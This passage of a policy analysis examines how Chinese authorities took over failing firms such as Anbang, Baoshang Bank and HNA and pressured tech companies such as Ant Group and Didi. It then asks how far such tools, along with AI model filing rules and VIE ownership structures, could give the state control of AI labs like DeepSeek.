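China has no procedure for expropriating a healthy technology company, but officials have taken control of some very large private companies that were in trouble. Three of the biggest were the insurer Anbang, Baoshang Bank in Inner Mongolia, and HNA, a conglomerate that owned an airline. At Anbang and Baoshang, officials used a regulatory takeover (*jieguan*), in which a regulator assumes a failing firm's management powers under a law governing its industry. No such law covered HNA, so Hainan's provincial government took charge informally and completed the process through a bankruptcy court.

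### What financial regulators can do

Article 144 of the Insurance Law lets the regulator take over an insurer that is seriously short of capital, or one whose illegal conduct harms the public interest and may endanger its solvency. Article 64 of the Commercial Bank Law, as it stood in 2019, allowed the takeover of a bank that had suffered, or was likely to suffer, a credit crisis that seriously affected its depositors.

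When the regulator takes over a company, it appoints a takeover group, which exercises all management powers for a fixed period. The regulator can extend this period to at most two years in total. The shareholders keep their shares, at least at first, and the company still owes its debts. Article 40 of the Banking Supervision Law also lets the regulator require directors, managers and other staff to carry out their duties as it directs.

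Lawmakers gave regulators these powers because a failing bank can lose its customers' savings and start a panic at other banks. The rules on generative AI give regulators no such powers. The CAC can stop a company from offering a chatbot, but it cannot appoint the company's managers.

### Anbang

Anbang began in 2004 as a small car insurer. It grew quickly by selling policies that worked like high-interest savings products and spent much of the money on foreign property such as the Waldorf Astoria hotel in New York. By early 2018 it claimed assets of CNY 1.97 trillion, according to Intelligent Insurer (2018).

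The authorities detained Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, in June 2017, and the insurance regulator sent inspectors into the company the same month. On 23 February 2018 the regulator announced a one-year takeover, saying Anbang's violations might seriously damage its ability to pay its debts. DW's *Beijing takes over Anbang insurance* (2018) reported that Wu was also facing prosecution for economic crimes.

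The takeover group included officials from the insurance regulator, the central bank and other agencies. One of them, He Xiaofeng, became Anbang's statutory representative, a post the chairman usually holds. *Anbang Assigned State Overseer* (2018), from the Chinese financial news outlet Caixin, explains that the statutory representative controls a company's operations and acts for it in dealings with outsiders. The regulator could therefore sign contracts in Anbang's name within weeks, while the old shareholders still owned the company.

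They did not own it for long. In April 2018 the insurance protection fund, a state-run fund that collects levies from insurers, put in CNY 60.804 billion. In June the regulator approved the transfer of 98.23% of Anbang to the fund, as Intelligent Insurer's *China takes full ownership of Anbang* reported. The percentage follows from the company's registered capital, which stayed at CNY 61.9 billion:

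60.804 / 61.9 ≈ 98.23%

Two state-owned companies, the carmaker SAIC and the oil company Sinopec, kept the other 1.77%. The private shareholders lost their entire stakes. Officials had a strong argument for this, because prosecutors accused Wu of diverting customers' money and using some of it to increase Anbang's capital. If the accusation was right, the customers had paid for many of the private shares.

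In May 2018 a Shanghai court convicted Wu of fraud and embezzlement, sentenced him to 18 years in prison and confiscated property worth CNY 10.5 billion. He appealed and lost.

Xinhua Silk Road reported that, at the start of the takeover, the regulator promised that Anbang would remain a private insurer and that private investors would buy into it. The regulator instead moved the main businesses into a new company, Dajia Insurance, which the protection fund owned almost entirely. The takeover ended in February 2020, at the two-year limit. The fund offered its stake in Dajia for about CNY 33.6 billion in 2021 but did not complete a sale. What remained of Anbang entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2024.

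### Baoshang Bank

Tomorrow Holding, a private conglomerate built by the financier Xiao Jianhua, owned 89% of Baoshang Bank and used it as a source of cash. Between 2005 and 2019, Tomorrow took CNY 156 billion out of the bank through 347 loans to 209 shell companies, and every loan went bad. These figures come from *Poor Corporate Governance Creates Risks at Banks Like Baoshang* by Zhou Xuedong (2020), who led the takeover team. Zhou also wrote that Tomorrow and the bank's insiders had captured the local regulators, some of whom took bribes.

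After Xiao came under investigation in January 2017, regulators first ordered Tomorrow to sell assets and return the money. More than two years later, on 24 May 2019, the central bank and the banking regulator took over Baoshang for a year, citing a severe credit risk. The central bank explained in an official question-and-answer text that Tomorrow's illegal use of Baoshang's funds had caused a credit crisis, which met the legal conditions for a takeover (translated in China Banking News' *Chinese Central Bank Seeks to Reassure Markets following Baoshang Bank Takeover*).

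The takeover team assumed all management powers at Baoshang and hired the state-owned China Construction Bank to run its daily business. Baoshang had about 4.7 million customers, so the authorities quickly promised to cover all personal deposits in full, along with company deposits and debts to other banks of up to CNY 50 million each.

Auditors then went through the accounts. On paper, the bank had assets of CNY 553.6 billion and liabilities of CNY 521.8 billion. In reality, its debts exceeded its assets by about CNY 220 billion, according to Caixin's *How China Prevented a Local Bank Crisis From Snowballing* (2020). Without help, its creditors would together have recovered about:

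(521.8 − 220) / 521.8 ≈ 58%

This agrees with the official review by the People's Bank of China (2020), which put the figure at under 60%. According to the review, the team first hoped to find investors whose payment for the bank would cover its losses, but the plan failed because nobody would invest until the state had covered them.

The state created a new bank, Mengshang Bank, which opened on 30 April 2020 and took over Baoshang's business in Inner Mongolia. Huishang Bank, an existing lender, took over its branches elsewhere. The deposit insurance fund, which collects premiums from banks, bought 27.5% of Mengshang for CNY 6.6 billion. Most of the remaining shares went to local governments and state-owned companies.

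Caixin puts the public money in the rescue at about CNY 170 billion. The central bank lent CNY 103.5 billion. *The Next Step for Deposit Insurance* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) reports that the deposit insurance fund spent CNY 67.6 billion on Baoshang in 2020, which would account for nearly all the rest.

The old bank kept the bad loans and went bankrupt. Tomorrow and the other shareholders lost their stakes. Holders of a CNY 6.5 billion bond also lost all their money, because its terms let the bank write it down to zero in a crisis, as Caixin's *Insolvent Baoshang Bank Won't Pay Up on $1 Billion Bond* (2020) reported. The liquidation ended in August 2021. A year later, a Shanghai court sentenced Xiao to 13 years in prison and fined Tomorrow CNY 55 billion.

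Mengshang has since made a small profit every year, so the rescue worked for the bank's customers. It was also much faster than the handling of China's previous bank failure. Hainan Development Bank closed in 1998, and its liquidation took more than 20 years.

### What a large depositor got back

According to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019), regulators guaranteed corporate depositors with more than CNY 50 million at Baoshang at least 80% of their money. They could claim the rest from the old bank, but by October 2020 it had assets of only CNY 447 million against liabilities of almost CNY 206 billion, enough to pay about 0.2% of what it owed.

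| Part of the deposit | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 80% × 500 million | CNY 400 million |
| Not guaranteed | 0.2% × 100 million | CNY 0.2 million |
| Total | | CNY 400.2 million |

This is the minimum. If the first CNY 50 million of larger deposits was also fully guaranteed, the company would have received CNY 410 million. Officials later put the average guarantee for large creditors at 90%, which would have given the company CNY 450 million. In an ordinary liquidation, deposit insurance would have paid only CNY 500,000, and the company would have recovered at most about CNY 300 million in all.

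The more another bank had lent Baoshang, the smaller the share it was guaranteed to recover. A bank that had lent CNY 500 million got at least 90% of it back, but one that had lent more than CNY 5 billion was guaranteed only 70%. An official on the takeover team said in Caixin's *Regulators Move to Restructure Troubled Baoshang Bank* (2019) that covering everyone in full would have encouraged financial institutions to buy risky products without checking them. Even so, 99.98% of Baoshang's corporate creditors had claims small enough to be covered in full.

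### Nine more companies in one day

In July 2020, regulators took control of nine other financial companies linked to Tomorrow. Tomorrow had been selling assets on regulators' orders for about three years, but the regulators worried that it was also moving assets between its subsidiaries for temporary relief and might be creating more long-term risks. A regulatory official told Caixin that the nine had to be taken over together because their businesses were so closely connected.

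The regulators had therefore given the owner a long time to sell voluntarily, even though its founder was already in custody. They acted suddenly only after slower methods had failed.

### HNA

HNA had grown from a regional airline into a conglomerate with about 100,000 employees. It owned some financial businesses but was not itself a bank or an insurer. It had borrowed heavily to buy all or part of companies abroad, including a quarter of the hotel group Hilton. The government restricted such purchases in 2017, and HNA was struggling to repay more than CNY 1 trillion of debt when the pandemic grounded its planes.

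On 29 February 2020, HNA announced that the Hainan government had formed a working group, at the company's request, to deal with its debts. No statute gave the province power over a private airline company's management. HNA needed state banks to keep lending to it and could hardly refuse the group's help, so the request was probably not entirely voluntary.

The working group controlled HNA for almost a year before any court was involved. Its head, Gu Gang, was also HNA's Party secretary. A Party secretary in a private company usually has little formal power, but the provincial government backed Gu, and HNA could not survive without it.

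Creditors asked the Hainan High People's Court to reorganise HNA in January 2021, and the court accepted the case on 10 February, according to Bird & Bird's *HNA Restructuring*. Under the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law, a company or its creditors can apply for reorganisation if the company cannot pay its debts and has too few assets to cover them, or if it is clearly likely to become unable to pay. The business keeps running while creditors vote on a plan, which can cut their claims and take away shareholders' stakes. The court can impose the plan on a group of creditors that votes against it.

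A court can appoint a liquidation group made up of officials as the company's administrator, so officials can keep control when a court procedure replaces a government working group.

In March 2021 the court pooled the assets and debts of HNA's parent company and 320 affiliates, so creditors of all 321 companies would share the same assets. Yicai Global's *Debt-Laden HNA Gains Chinese Court Approval for Restructuring Plan* puts the companies' combined debts at CNY 746.7 billion and their assets at CNY 253.2 billion, about 34% of the debts. The listed airline, airport and retail businesses each had a separate plan.

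HNA had hoped that state investors would hold the airline for a while, but the working group wanted a private owner. Caixin's *Who Gets What in HNA's Complex Bankruptcy Restructuring* (2021) describes bids from three private companies. Juneyao, a Shanghai airline, seemed the natural buyer and offered CNY 35 billion. Fosun, a conglomerate, offered less than CNY 30 billion for a 30% stake. Liaoning Fangda, a steelmaker that had never run an airline, won with an offer of CNY 41 billion for about 25%.

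Fangda had plenty of cash, and CNY 3 billion of its offer went towards a politically awkward debt. HNA had sold high-interest investment products to more than 60,000 people, about 23,000 of them its own employees. The plan favoured the people the airline most needed to keep. Pilots and cabin crew could each get up to CNY 190,000 of this money back in cash, while outside investors each got CNY 70,000. HNA explained this by saying that the cash came mainly from the new investors, who would pay only if the whole plan went through.

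The province kept the airports. Hainan Development, a state-owned company, became the largest shareholder of HNA's airport business with about 29%.

On 24 September 2021, HNA announced that police had detained its chairman and co-founder, Chen Feng, and its chief executive, Tan Xiangdong, on suspicion of crimes. The province already controlled the company through the working group, which had run it for a year and a half. The detentions removed the two men who could most easily have organised opposition to the plan, less than a month before the creditors voted, though there is no public evidence that this was the purpose.

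About 90% of the creditors backed the plan, according to Estates Gazette's *HNA Group restructuring offers path for Evergrande*, and the court approved it on 31 October. Creditors of the 321 companies each got up to CNY 30,000 in cash and, for the rest of what they were owed, shares in a trust that would pay them as the companies earned money or sold assets. Fangda and Hainan Development took control of their businesses in December. The creation of the trust on 24 April 2022 completed the reorganisation.

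### The three cases compared

| | Anbang | Baoshang Bank | HNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problem | Illegal conduct that threatened its solvency | Insolvency after its owner took the money | More debt than it could repay |
| Legal power | Insurance Law | Commercial Bank Law and Banking Supervision Law, then bankruptcy | None at first, then Enterprise Bankruptcy Law |
| Who took charge | Insurance regulator, with other agencies | Central bank and banking regulator | Hainan government |
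| Main new money | CNY 60.8 billion from the insurance protection fund | About CNY 170 billion of public money, much of it loans | CNY 41 billion from Fangda, a private company |
| Creditors | Anbang's debts to customers stayed in force | Small ones paid in full, large ones about 90% | Small cash payments and shares in a trust |
| Old owners | Private shareholders lost everything | Lost everything | Lost the parent company to its creditors |
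| Founder or controller | 18 years in prison | 13 years in prison | Detained |
| Result | Dajia Insurance, under state ownership | Mengshang Bank, mostly under state ownership | Private airline, state-led airports, creditor-owned trust |
| Time from takeover to completion | 24 months | 27 months | 26 months |

Officials gained control much faster than the last row suggests. At Anbang and Baoshang, the takeover groups had full management powers from the first day, and Anbang's ownership changed hands within four months. Dealing with the debts took most of the remaining time.

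The state also did not always want to keep the companies it took over. The working group at HNA declined to put the airline under state ownership, and the regulators at Anbang and Baoshang looked for outside investors. State bodies came to own Dajia and most of Mengshang largely because private buyers would not pay enough.

### How much of this applies to an AI lab

Very few of the conditions that let officials take over these companies exist at a solvent AI lab. DeepSeek raised more than CNY 150 billion in 2026, and nothing public suggests that it is struggling to pay its debts. Alibaba and Tencent make large profits. The takeover laws do not cover any of the three as technology companies. Regulators could take over WeBank, an online bank whose largest shareholder is Tencent, but this would not give them control of Tencent or its AI team.

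The legislature could still use the financial laws as a model for taking over AI labs, copying the articles on takeover groups but making danger to public safety, rather than to depositors, the grounds for a takeover. Under such a law, the state could overnight put an official in charge of DeepSeek who could sign contracts for it, instruct its engineers and give a foreign partner access to its computers. A takeover comes closest of the existing instruments to what a joint project would need, because the state would control the weights, code and computers without first having to settle who owns the company.

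The owners of Anbang and Baoshang had a weak claim to compensation, since their companies had hidden losses or had sold shares paid for with customers' money. Ownership would cause trouble later in a takeover of DeepSeek, because its owners hold shares of real value. A regulator that took those shares without paying for them would be expropriating property, whatever the new law called it.

The state also has no special fund to pay for taking over an AI company. Banks and insurers pay for most of their own rescues through premiums and levies, but AI companies pay into no similar fund. The deposit insurance fund held only CNY 130.4 billion at the end of 2025, according to Caixin's *China's Bank Bailout Fund Spending Hits Six-Year Low* (2026). That is about a fifth of DeepSeek's valuation.

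The state could use bankruptcy to take over a weaker company. A start-up that spends far more than it earns might rent its chips on credit from a state-backed data centre and borrow from a state bank. If both demanded payment after investors had lost interest, a creditor could ask a court to reorganise the start-up, and the reorganisation plan could give its shares to a state buyer. HNA's court case took about ten months from the petition to the handover of the main businesses. But a rich shareholder could stop the process by paying the debts, as Alibaba probably could for Moonshot.

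Prosecuting a founder would also be an uncertain way to take control of a company. Courts can confiscate a convicted person's property for certain crimes, as Wu's judges did, and this can include shares. But the confiscation would not cover other investors' shares, and Wu's case took almost a year from detention to sentence. At all three companies, the state gained control through a takeover group, a working group or a bankruptcy court, and the criminal cases mainly removed the old leaders.

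The biggest difference between these companies and a lab is the staff. Baoshang's value lay in its branches and its loans to sound borrowers, and that of HNA's airline lay in its planes and routes. Most employees wanted to keep their jobs, and new managers could run the business with the existing staff. A lab's best researchers can easily find other work, and a takeover that began with the founder's arrest would give them a strong reason to leave.

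Regulators have therefore used other methods to change solvent technology companies. For example, they used fines and orders to restructure the payments company Ant Group.

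## Penalties and forced restructurings of technology firms

A regulator that wants to change a solvent technology company usually starts with something the company needs, such as a licence, the registration of a product or permission to sell shares to the public. Officials can withhold it, open an investigation, impose a fine, or summon the founder for a talk. These measures don't transfer ownership, but regulators used them at Ant Group to stop the largest share sale ever planned and move its lending into a new licensed company, and within three years Ant's founder had given up control.

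### Investigations, interviews and guidance

Chinese regulators often begin with a *yuetan*, an official interview in which they tell executives what is wrong with their business. The company then "rectifies" itself by drawing up a plan, revising it in response to the regulators' comments and reporting on its progress. Unlike a fine, an interview usually produces no decision that the company can challenge in court. Executives comply because the same officials also control licences and fines.

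On 24 December 2020, China's market regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba for forcing merchants to choose between its platform and its rivals'. Angela Zhang recalls in an interview published as Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024) that Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% the next day, reducing the company's market value by over $100 billion. She believes the agency meant to damage Alibaba's reputation, since it had never before announced an investigation this way.

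The fine came in April 2021. The Anti-Monopoly Law allows between 1% and 10% of the previous year's sales, and the regulator chose 4% of Alibaba's sales in China in 2019:

4% × CNY 455.7 billion ≈ CNY 18.2 billion

Alibaba's fine of about $2.8 billion was a record for a Chinese antitrust case but a small fraction of what its shareholders had lost in one day in December 2020. The share price rose when the fine became public because investors had feared worse.

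The regulator sent Alibaba the penalty decision with a letter of "administrative guidance", in which it told the company to overhaul its compliance and report back for three years. Days later, officials summoned 34 technology companies and gave them a month to look for similar problems in their own businesses, an informal demand that carried more force because Alibaba had just been penalized.

### Ant Group

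Ant runs Alipay, one of China's two main payment apps. By 2020 it earned much of its income from arranging small loans through Alipay's Huabei service, which works like a credit card, and its Jiebei service, which lends cash. Banks supplied nearly all the money, and Ant kept about 2% of the loans on its own books. It planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise at least $34 billion.

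The planned listing valued Ant at about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan Chase was worth. Zhang explains that Ant presented itself as a technology company, which helped it avoid financial licences and capital rules and gave it about four times the valuation of a financial firm. Regulators worried about a bubble. In late October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, criticised them in a speech for stifling innovation, and they reported the matter to the top leadership.

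On 2 November, four financial regulators interviewed Ma and two Ant executives. Draft rules published the same day would have required online lenders to provide at least 30% of the money for loans made jointly with banks. Ant's platform had about CNY 2.1 trillion in loans outstanding. If the rule had applied to all of them, Ant's own share would have needed to rise from roughly CNY 42 billion to CNY 630 billion. On 3 November, the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing, and Ant then halted its Hong Kong listing.

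In late December the regulators interviewed Ant again and made five demands. According to the central bank's English text, *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, Ant had to set up a financial holding company with enough capital, improve its corporate governance, and change its lending, insurance and wealth management, among other things. A financial holding company owns several kinds of financial business, and the central bank supervises the whole group. DW noted that the regulators did not call for a break-up.

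Ant's rectification plan was ready in April 2021. Caixin's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021) reported that Ant had drawn it up under the regulators' guidance and would convert the whole company into a financial holding company. According to China Banking News, Ant would also cut the improper links between Alipay and its loan products, give customers more choice of payment methods and run its credit scoring under a licence. The plan stayed private, and TechNode's *Deciphering the Ant Group rectification plan* (2021) noted that outsiders knew it only from two very brief statements.

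State-owned companies took stakes in Ant's newly licensed businesses. In June 2021 a consumer finance company, half owned by Ant, opened in Chongqing to take over Huabei and Jiebei. When it raised more capital in late 2022, a company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10%. Ant also set up a credit-scoring venture, Qiantang, in which Ant and a tourism group owned by Zhejiang province each held 35%. The central bank accepted Qiantang's licence application in November 2021 but took three years to approve it. These state stakes are much larger than the usual special management share and are in the businesses that regulators cared about most.

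Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Until then, Ma had the final say in a company that controlled two partnerships holding more than half of Ant's shares. Under the new arrangement, Ma and nine others, mostly managers and employees, each vote independently, which cut Ma's share of the votes from 53.46% to 6.2%. Ma's financial interest stayed the same. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2022 that regulators did not demand the change but approved of it, though Ma had good reason to anticipate what they wanted. The change also delayed any new listing, because the Shanghai technology exchange requires two years without a change of controller.

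On 7 July 2023, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries CNY 7.123 billion, including confiscated income, for breaches of rules on governance, consumer protection, payments and money laundering. They also said that the large platform companies had fixed most of the problems in their financial businesses. The central bank had not yet announced a holding company licence for Ant.

| Step | What the public saw | Published legal order? |
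|---|---|---|
| Interview of Ma, November 2020 | A one-sentence notice | No |
| Halt to the Shanghai listing, November 2020 | The exchange's decision, citing listing rules | Yes |
| Rectification demands, December 2020 | A central bank official's answers to the press | No |
| Rectification plan, April 2021 | Short statements | No |
| Consumer finance and credit scoring ventures, 2021 to 2024 | Regulators' approvals | Yes, as licences |
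| End of Ma's control, January 2023 | Ant's own announcement | No |
| Fine, July 2023 | Penalty announcements | Yes |

Regulators therefore used published orders to stop the listing, license the new businesses and punish past conduct, but not to reorganise the company or remove Ma. They also had real grounds for intervening, because an unlicensed lender of Ant's size would worry officials in most countries, and the rules on financial holding companies had taken effect on 1 November 2020, before the listing date.

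The day after the fine, Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued it at about $78.5 billion, roughly a quarter of its planned listing value. The fine, about $1 billion, accounted for less than 1% of that drop. Most of the drop probably reflected that Ant was now growing more slowly and needed more capital for each loan.

### Didi

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from signing up new users. On 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. Existing customers could still book rides.

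The legal basis for the review was weak, because the rules then in force mainly covered purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids and telecoms networks. The rules were revised in 2022 to expressly require a review before a company with data on more than a million users could list abroad.

Didi announced in December 2021 that it would delist from the New York Stock Exchange, and it did so in June 2022, when its shares were more than 80% below their listing price. Bloomberg had reported that officials asked Didi's managers for a plan to delist, but the CAC had published no order to do so.

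In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced that it had fined Didi CNY 8.026 billion for violating the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and its two top executives CNY 1 million each. The company's fine was about 4.6% of its 2021 revenue, close to the 5% maximum under the personal information law. Didi's founders kept control of the company, and its app returned to the app stores in January 2023 after a year and a half.

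### What the campaign cost

Between late 2020 and 2022, regulators also fined the food delivery company Meituan and restricted some of Tencent's mergers. The government ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars. According to Zhang, Chinese technology giants lost $2 trillion in value between their peak in early 2021 and March 2022. Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More* puts the cost at more than $1 trillion. These totals depend heavily on the companies and dates chosen.

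It is hard to know how much of this Chinese regulators caused. The one-day fall in Alibaba's shares after a surprise announcement is good evidence, because little else happened to Alibaba that day. The two-year totals are much weaker evidence, because in the same period American regulators threatened to remove Chinese companies from US exchanges, interest rates rose, cities went into Covid-19 lockdown and the property market collapsed. Alibaba was also losing customers to newer rivals.

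China's leadership signalled support for internet companies in late 2022, but in mid-2024 Zhang described Alibaba and Tencent as much smaller than they had been. Zhang sees this as a sign of lasting damage to investors' confidence and to the entrepreneurial spirit. A sceptic could reply that if regulation had been the main cause, the shares should have recovered more once it eased.

The investment figures are also mixed. Preqin, a data company, counted a record of about $131 billion in venture investment in China in 2021, midway through the campaign. Zhang observed money moving from consumer apps to advanced technology, as Beijing wanted. The decline came later. Using data from the company IT Juzi, the Financial Times reported in 2024 that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. But databases often miss start-ups until they raise money, so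 the counts for recent years are too low, and 2018 was two years before the campaign began.

Venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups was still falling in early 2025, down almost half from a year earlier. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the decline to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny. Investors have since returned to the leading labs. In July 2026, while DeepSeek was also raising money, Zhipu announced a sale of about HK$31.4 billion of new shares in Hong Kong, according to the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree (July 2026).

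### Why regulation swings

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) explains the campaign with what she calls the dynamic pyramid model, in which China's leaders sit at the top, with regulators, companies and the public below. Regulators answer to the leaders, not to voters or independent courts, so they watch for signals from above. While the leaders favoured technology companies, most regulators did very little because acting against one risked contradicting the leaders, and problems built up. Once the leaders signalled a change, every agency wanted to prove its loyalty, and regulators overreached.

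They also tend to stop late. Bad news passes through several layers of officials who have reasons to soften it, so the leaders learn of the damage only when it is severe, and then reverse course abruptly. Zhang sees the same pattern in China's Covid-19 policy, which went from strict lockdowns to almost no restrictions within weeks. She characterizes the system by its hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

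Other explanations focus more on the leaders' motives. Zhang cites the China specialists Barry Naughton and Jude Blanchette, who suggest that Xi's administration wanted to let officials show their loyalty and competence before the 2022 Party congress. Others saw an overdue attempt to restrain monopolies. Zhang finds some truth in both views and thinks the regulators' original concerns about Ant were genuine.

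In Carnegie's simpler account, the Party tightens control when it feels technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosens it when it feels weak. This fits the years before 2025 well but gives no clear prediction for a period when the labs are strong and the economy is not. Zhang's model better explains why many agencies moved at once and went too far, though it doesn't predict when the leaders will change their minds. Under either account, a lab that officials leave alone today could face several regulators within weeks.

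### Filing an AI model

The CAC controls AI labs most regularly through a registration procedure. A company must file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people before offering it to the Chinese public. This covers any popular chatbot. According to a guide from Guangzhou's city government, the developer applies to the provincial internet office, which passes the file to the CAC in Beijing, and the CAC publishes a filing number if the service passes. An app that uses someone else's filed model needs only a lighter local registration.

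The CAC can refuse or delay a filing. Carnegie reports that the agency's teams have also audited models, focusing heavily on the models' answers to politically sensitive questions.

The procedure has become faster and more common. Companies filed 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives a total of 796 by the end of February 2026. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing's city government says it has cut the average wait there to two months by assigning officials to guide applicants individually.

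The CAC still enforces the rules. In April 2026 it began a campaign against AI abuses that also checked whether developers had filed their large models and how they secured their training data. By July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open datasets. The CAC's announcement, which Merits & Tree summarises, mentions DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and MiniMax only as examples of good compliance. OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the campaign removed or penalised another 2,400 apps. The known targets were mostly small products and harmful content rather than the leading labs.

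Filing gives the CAC only limited control over a lab. The 2023 rules exempt research and development that does not provide services to the Chinese public, so DeepSeek can train a model and use it internally without a filing number. The procedure also does not let the CAC obtain the weights or choose what the lab trains next.

A stock listing gives officials more leverage over a company. In June 2026, the securities regulator and the Shanghai exchange opened a route for large-model companies to list on the exchange's technology board under a standard for companies that may not yet be profitable, according to Merits & Tree's June digest. DeepSeek, which is reportedly preparing to list there, would need approval from both. Its investors would be waiting to sell their shares, as Ant's investors were in 2020.

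Officials also guide AI labs informally. Carnegie cites reports that Zhejiang province screens investors before they meet DeepSeek's leaders and has told headhunters to stop recruiting the company's staff. If the reports are right, provincial officials can influence who finances DeepSeek and who hires its engineers without publishing any rule.

### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026 the CAC turned its attention to the leading labs after the American company Anthropic published a 154-page report on 10 September accusing seven Chinese companies of misconduct. Anthropic accused them of passing their customers' requests to its Claude models and collecting the answers. Using a stronger model's answers to train a weaker one is called distillation. Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges, including more than 151 million by Alibaba, about 23 million by Moonshot and over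 12 million by DeepSeek.

The CAC then opened an investigation, The Information reported in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of the matter. According to Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026), the agency summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, summarised press reports that officials feared Chinese military, police and company data had reached an American firm.

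By 22 September, no penalty had followed and neither company had commented. No outcome appears to have become public since. The CAC was reportedly concerned about the data that left China, not the copying of an American model. Two days before Anthropic's report, American agencies had suggested that Beijing may have known about the copying.

The inquiry shows that the CAC can gain access to China's two best-known AI start-ups within days, without going to court. It is less certain what the CAC could then do to them. DeepSeek could easily pay a fine of up to 5% of revenue from the more than CNY 150 billion it raised this year. Removing its app, as happened to Didi, would hurt its business in China, but it could still train models. Delaying its listing would upset investors, though Liang Wenfeng does not need the money soon. Moonshot is probably easier to pressure because it depends more on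 outside capital.

If Beijing wanted Liang to give up control of DeepSeek, it could copy its approach to Ant. Regulators would call DeepSeek in for an interview, and DeepSeek would then draw up its own plan, set up a new company with a state partner, and voluntarily change its voting arrangements. This could work, but just ending Ma's control of Ant took 26 months, and a similar delay would give DeepSeek's researchers plenty of time to leave.

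These powers suit a treaty that limits AI development, such as Forethought's, better than a joint project that absorbs whole labs. Even for a treaty, officials would need a new rule that covers large training runs, not just services offered to the public. The NDRC announced in July 2026 that it would speed up work on a national AI law, which could include such a rule.

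## Offshore holding companies and foreign shareholders

Foreign investors own large parts of several companies that train China's leading models. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and MiniMax all have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, and Moonshot was closing its own in November 2026. The foreign investors own shares in the parent, which controls at least part of the Chinese business by contract. A Chinese company that an offshore firm controls this way, without owning its shares, is called a variable interest entity (VIE). The lab and the people who own it on paper are in China, so a state takeover would not require authority over the Cayman parent, which Beijing lacks.

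### Building a VIE

A Chinese founder might want American venture capital for a chatbot company that needs a licence limiting foreign ownership. The founder's lawyers would build an offshore holding structure in five steps.

1. The founder and the investors set up a parent company in the Cayman Islands. Investors buy shares in this company, which can later list in New York or Hong Kong.
2. The parent sets up a Hong Kong company, mainly because dividends from the mainland to Hong Kong can qualify for a lower tax rate.
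3. The Hong Kong company sets up a wholly foreign-owned subsidiary on the mainland. It can hire engineers and buy servers, but it cannot hold the restricted licence.
4. The founder and perhaps a trusted colleague, both Chinese citizens, register a separate company in their own names and obtain the licence for it. They are nominees, who hold the shares for the benefit of the offshore parent.
5. The foreign-owned subsidiary signs a set of contracts with the licensed company and its nominees.

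| Contract | What it does |
|---|---|
| Loan | The subsidiary lends the nominees the money to fund the licensed company |
| Pledge | The nominees pledge their shares as security |
| Option | The subsidiary, or a buyer it chooses, can buy the shares at the lowest price the law allows |
| Proxy | The nominees hand their votes to someone the subsidiary appoints |
| Services | The licensed company pays fees that can absorb nearly all its profit |

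The contracts let the parent count the licensed company's revenue as its own. An investor in the parent can vote at its meetings, receive its dividends and sue its directors in a Cayman court. The investor also has an indirect interest in the foreign-owned subsidiary's assets, but owns no part of the licensed company. If the nominees break the contracts, the subsidiary has to bring the claim, usually before a Chinese court or arbitration body.

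It therefore matters which Chinese company holds a lab's weights and chips. The licensed company (the VIE) usually holds the essential assets as well as the licences, according to Conventus Law, a legal news site. Alibaba, by contrast, has told its investors that it keeps most assets in foreign-owned subsidiaries and only the restricted licences and businesses in VIEs. Either way, a Chinese company owns the assets, and its managers answer to Chinese officials.

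The structure depends heavily on the people who run the Chinese side. In 2010 the head of T2CN, a Shanghai games company controlled by Taiwan's GigaMedia, refused to hand over the company's official seals and registration papers. Chinese companies need their seals to sign contracts and deal with banks. GigaMedia lost control of T2CN and had to remove the company from its accounts.

### A structure that the law tolerates

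Chinese companies first adopted variable interest entities (VIEs) because of limits on foreign ownership. China's negative list, which sets out the sectors closed or restricted to foreign investors, caps foreign ownership at 50% for most companies offering value-added telecoms services, a category that includes many internet businesses. According to a draft prospectus filed in Hong Kong in 2026, a trial has lifted the cap for some of these services in Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen, but not for online news, publishing or video. The 2023 rules on generative AI set no separate limit and only require foreign investors to follow existing law. Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) describes foreign investment in large language models as a grey area.

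The 2019 Foreign Investment Law does not mention VIEs. A 2015 draft would have treated control by contract as foreign investment and put most of China's internet companies in breach of the ownership limits. The legislature dropped that wording from the final law but left a clause covering investment by "other means" that statutes or the State Council may specify. The State Council could therefore bring VIEs under the law without new legislation.

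The securities regulator went further towards accepting VIEs in its 2023 rules on overseas listings, which expressly provide for them, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China introduces new filing regime for overseas securities offerings and listings* (2023) explains. The rules apply to companies that do business mainly in China and list abroad based on a Chinese company's assets or profits, wherever the parent is registered. But the rules, in a bilingual text on the website of the Hong Kong exchange operator HKEX, also require these companies to obey the laws on foreign investment, so VIEs are not exempt from ownership limits.

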